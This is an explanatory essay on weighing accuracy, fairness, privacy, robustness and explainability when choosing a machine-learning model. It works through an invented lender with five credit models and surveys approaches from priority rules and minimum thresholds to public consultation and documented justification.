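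The lender's choice of model depends on the limits it sets. If it accepts a gap of at most 5 points and an advantage of at most 5%, B exceeds the gap limit, A and C exceed the advantage limit, and only D remains. If it raises the advantage limit to 12%, A also qualifies, and its 90% accuracy makes it the better choice.

If the lender uses weights instead of limits, the winner still depends on which weights it picks. If it subtracts a third of a point from accuracy for each point of gap and each point of leakage, A scores highest with 84.7, and D scores 83.7. If it subtracts a full point, D scores highest with 79, and A falls to 74. Other weights make B or C the winner.

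The measures can also mislead. The 12% is an average, so it does not show whether an attacker can identify some past borrowers with certainty. The model with the smallest gap is not always the best for the worse-served group. If that group makes up a fifth of applicants, A is correct for 86.8% of its members, while C, with half the gap, is correct for 86.4%.

### Usefulness first

The simplest rule is to pick the most accurate model, which is model A. Cresswell rejects this rule but gives the main argument for it in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, which is that no amount of debiasing or robustness makes an inaccurate model useful. Model A makes 400 more correct decisions than D per 10,000 applicants, whereas a membership attack on the lender may never happen.

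Cresswell replies that even an accurate model is useless until someone deploys it, which requires complying with laws on fairness and privacy. But this justifies the other properties only as far as the law protects them. A stronger objection to putting usefulness first is that the benefits and harms can fall on different people. Suppose a clinic uses the records of HIV patients to train a model that predicts missed appointments. One more point of accuracy saves the staff a few phone calls, but a leak could reveal someone's diagnosis, so usefulness is a poor first priority here.

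Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, call this kind of rule the "dominant aspects" approach. The approach takes little effort, but they warn that developers may choose the property to put first because it is cheap or easy to implement, without weighing the risks.

### Minimum levels, then accuracy

Another approach is to set a minimum for every property and choose the most accurate model that meets them all. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, guidance for companies that build AI systems, recommends identifying which measures conflict and considering a limit for each measure. Its example is a developer that puts user privacy first and accepts lower accuracy within set bounds.

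The best argument for limits is that they protect individuals even when exceeding them would benefit many others. The lender may not expose past borrowers beyond the limit, however many applicants would gain from a more accurate model. An auditor can also check a limit more easily than a general promise to balance interests.

Where the law sets no numerical limit, the developer can derive one from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose the lender decides that an attacker who starts out 50% sure that Ana once borrowed from it should never become more than 75% sure. Under pure DP, this requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. DP-SGD does not give a pure guarantee, so a lender using it would need to limit the attack's success rate instead.

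Limits work badly when data is scarce. Training at $\varepsilon = 1.1$ on the records of only 200 patients with a rare disease might produce a model that gives everyone the same answer. That model would meet limits on leakage and on unequal error rates but would be useless for diagnosis. It would fail a limit on accuracy, and perhaps every other model would too.

Small measurement errors also matter when a developer sets limits. If the lender tests D on 400 people from the smaller group and D is right about 83% of them, that figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points. D's true gap could easily be above 5 points even though its measured gap is 4. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will tend to select one that measured well by chance.

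A strict ranking is a more rigid version of this approach. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a program that chooses between actions by comparing the priorities of the rules each would break. If the rule against serious harm has priority 90 and the privacy rule has 40, the program discloses confidential information in an emergency, even without a written exception for emergencies. An institution can change the numbers or declare a property "hard", which prevents lower-level tradeoffs from overriding it.

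Always ranking one property above another suits actions that either break a rule or don't, but all five credit models leak private information to some degree. If the lender always ranked privacy above fairness, it would choose B over D, accepting a fairness gap of 9 points instead of 4 to reduce the attacker's advantage by one point.

### Weighing all the properties from the start

Cresswell argues that developers should consider all the properties together before building anything. The evidence is a survey of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (how well a model indicates when it is unsure). For every pair, the survey found published cases in which a method for one property harmed the other, and for nearly every pair it found harm in both directions. The survey excluded beneficial interactions by design, so it shows that conflicts are widespread but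 not how often a given combination will cause one.

Cresswell recommends six steps for developers:

1. List the relevant properties before development and rank them for the intended use, together with the model's users and the people it will judge. Decide which properties cannot be compromised.
2. Choose a measure for each property and automate the tests where possible.
3. Before adding a protection, consider how it might affect the other properties.
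4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harmful interaction is.
5. After adding a protection, measure its effect on every other property, not just on accuracy.
6. When properties conflict, use the ranking from the first step to decide.

The fifth step matters most when different teams work on one model. Suppose a bank checks its credit model for fairness in March and finds a small gap. In May, its privacy team retrains the model with DP-SGD and checks only accuracy and $\varepsilon$. The March result is not reliable evidence about the new model, because clipping and noise can widen the gap. The bank has to repeat every test after every change, including a change meant only to improve privacy.

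Language models need the same routine. Cresswell cites work in which fine-tuning a model for alignment on one topic weakened the safeguards from its earlier training. In another case, fine-tuning on harmless data to reduce false statements made a model worse at declining to answer when it was unsure.

Ranking the properties in advance makes it harder for developers to invent reasons for choosing a model they already like, but they have to do it before they know how much improving one property will worsen another. A lender that ranked privacy first might not have expected that removing the last point of leakage would lower fairness by 5 points. The fourth step helps, since Cresswell accepts that a small harm to one property may be worth a larger gain in another. AWS goes further and advises developers to reconsider their limits once they know the conflicts. That is sensible for the lender,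 but it also makes it easy for developers to move a limit until a model they favour passes.

The full procedure may also be excessive for a small, low-risk system. Four optional protections give 16 combinations, and scoring each on accuracy and the four properties takes 80 measurements. Adding the protections one at a time takes far fewer measurements but can miss a better combination.

### Letting the affected people decide

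Developers rarely suffer from their own models' leaks or wrong refusals, so they have reason to ask the people who do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 36 members of the public weighed those two properties in citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each of the two juries spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. The jurors then voted anonymously for one of three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, the second matched the expert and gave partial explanations, and the third beat the expert and explained nothing.

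| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Screening job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

One statement about kidney matching compared it to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the two non-medical cases, jurors put more weight on explanations because these could help people improve their prospects and help staff find biases. In the job applicant case, Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. The organizers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes do not show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation in practice.

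*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, September 2026) reported a larger but much shorter exercise. The survey covered 777 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant imagined being one of four people: a prisoner, a job applicant, a mortgage client or an insurance applicant. The exercise took about 15 minutes on average. Participants answered four of eight tradeoff questions, so each result below comes from roughly 95 people. Every question had four options, two favouring each side.

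| Share who preferred | Prison sentence | Job application | Mortgage | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 80% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy over protection from tampering | 60% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| Privacy over fairness | 37% | 24% | 60% | 54% |
| Privacy over protection from tampering | 51% | 43% | 67% | 52% |

The privacy questions concerned membership inference. For health insurance, the reported 54% does not match the paper's own breakdown, which adds up to 61%.

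Majorities chose accuracy over fairness in all four situations, but the wording probably contributed. Bosri and colleagues described a biased system as one that favours brunettes. The options ranged from a system that strongly favours brunettes but otherwise gives correct results to one that has no favouritism but gives highly incorrect results. The researchers chose hair colour to avoid existing stereotypes, and "favours" to reduce the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalizing another, although favouring one group can shut others out. The mortgage result therefore does not show that three quarters of people would accept a credit model that is worse for an ethnic minority.

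Participants' preference between privacy and fairness varied by scenario, but so did the secret at risk. Membership inference could reveal that a prisoner was wealthy, a job applicant had a criminal record, a mortgage client belonged to a minority, or an insurance applicant had depression. Some participants thought employers should know about criminal records, which may explain why only 24% put privacy first in the job scenario. The results suggest that a developer should consider the particular secret a model could reveal rather than privacy in general.

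Before they saw any tradeoffs, 72.5% of participants in the mortgage scenario found it acceptable for an employee to assess the risk of non-payment, and 46.2% found it acceptable for an AI system. In the insurance scenario, the figures were 49% and 48%. A lender that only asks the public to choose among its five models leaves out the option of having a loan officer decide.

Majority voting works poorly when a small group bears the harm. If 90% of applicants gain from a model that often wrongly refuses the other 10%, the majority could vote for it. People may also misjudge risks they don't understand. Some of Bosri and colleagues' participants thought automated systems were objective and treated everyone equally, and Cresswell notes that people without technical training struggle with guarantees stated as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Hearing experts for five days can correct some of a jury's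 misunderstandings. But consultation is better for finding out which harms people mind than for deciding how much harm a minority should accept.

### Measures that avoid part of the conflict

Before choosing between properties, a developer can look for changes that make the choice easier. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023), which catalogues ten interactions between these kinds of properties, mentions several such changes.

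**Limiting access** could let the lender keep A's accuracy while reducing the practical risk from its leakage. If only loan officers can query the model and applicants never see exact scores, outsiders have much less to attack. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu suggest giving trusted parties more detail than the public, and letting a trusted auditor review a system when publishing its details would help people abuse it. But limits on access fail if someone steals the model, and they don't help if the developer plans to publish it.

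Collecting less data protects privacy because nobody can steal a field that the lender never collected, but it can reduce accuracy. In an example that Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues adapt, a bank that identifies customers by voice raises accuracy by 10% when it also collects pictures of their faces. The lender could train its model with and without each field and stop collecting those that make no measurable difference to accuracy.

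**More data for small groups** can improve several properties at once. With more records from younger borrowers, the model depends less on memorizing each one, DP noise hides less of the patterns the group shares, and accuracy for that group should rise. This conflicts with collecting less data only if the lender wants the same fields from everyone it adds, and it can often collect fewer fields from more people instead.

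**Explaining decisions only to the person affected** tells Ana the reasons for the decision about her without giving competitors a public service to query. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu advise fitting explanations to their audience, so a regulator could get more detail than Ana.

A developer can also restrict a model's use. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu give the example of a medical system approved only for an ethnic group with enough good training data. This avoids unreliable predictions for everyone else, but denies them any benefit from the system.

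### How the setting changes the order

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) concludes that which model to choose depends on how it will be used, its data, the risk of misuse and what its users need to understand. Differences in these factors can reverse the order in which a developer ranks the properties.

For a model that reads scans inside a hospital, accuracy for every group of patients should usually come first. A missed tumour can kill, patients have little reason to tamper with their scans, and outsiders cannot query the model. The juries' votes on strokes and kidneys suggest that many patients would accept a more accurate system without an explanation. But if the hospital publishes the model, privacy becomes much more important, because learning that someone's scan was in the training data may reveal their diagnosis.

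For a spam filter, robustness to altered inputs comes first, because senders keep rewriting messages to get through. A detailed explanation of why the filter blocked a message would help the sender get the next one through. A single mistake usually does little harm, because the recipient can find the message in the spam folder. Fairness becomes a higher priority if the filter often blocks messages written in a particular dialect, and privacy does if the developer trained it on customers' private email.

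Anyone can send hostile prompts to a public language model, and its developer cannot check each user's purpose. Before release, the developer should set strict minimums for how well the model resists those prompts and avoids reproducing personal data. Fairness is harder to settle in advance because it depends on what people use the model for. A company that uses the model to screen job applicants has to run its own fairness tests for that task.

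Loan applicants have a strong motive to change their entries, but the lender can check payslips and bank statements. Better checks could let the lender use less adversarial training, and so lose less accuracy and avoid widening the gaps between groups.

### Justifying and recording the choice

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues propose that developers identify conflicts before building a system, set priorities or weights, and then justify and document each tradeoff. For the justification, they borrow from medical ethics six conditions that any decision to override one principle for another should meet. The next table applies these conditions to the invented example, supposing that the lender wants to choose A over D even though A leaks more.

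| Condition | What the lender should record |
|---|---|
| The reasons for the priority are stronger than those against it | 400 more correct decisions per 10,000 applicants, compared with the harm of exposing past borrowers |
| The purpose is realistically achievable | Evidence that A stays more accurate on recent applicants |
| No morally better alternative exists | Results for D, for a readable model and for training with more data |
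| The infringement is as small as possible | Attempts to reduce A's leakage at the same accuracy |
| The developer minimizes the side effects | Limits on who can query the model and what scores they see |
| The decision treats those affected impartially | Leakage and errors for each group, not just averages |

A may well fail the last condition, because models often leak more about small groups than they do on average. If most of the 12% advantage comes from a few hundred young borrowers, the lender would be sacrificing those borrowers' privacy to improve accuracy for everyone.

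The conditions do not guarantee that two developers will agree. One who maximizes total benefit might choose A, while one who puts the worst-off first might choose D to protect the most exposed borrowers. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that medicine has shared goals, a long professional history and ways to hold practitioners accountable, which AI development largely lacks.

A written record partly makes up for this, because it lets an auditor or a later developer challenge the reasons. AWS advises recording the final limits, the conflicts found and the justification for each tradeoff. The lender should also record when it set each limit, because an auditor needs to know if it raised the leakage limit from 5% to 12% after seeing A's accuracy.
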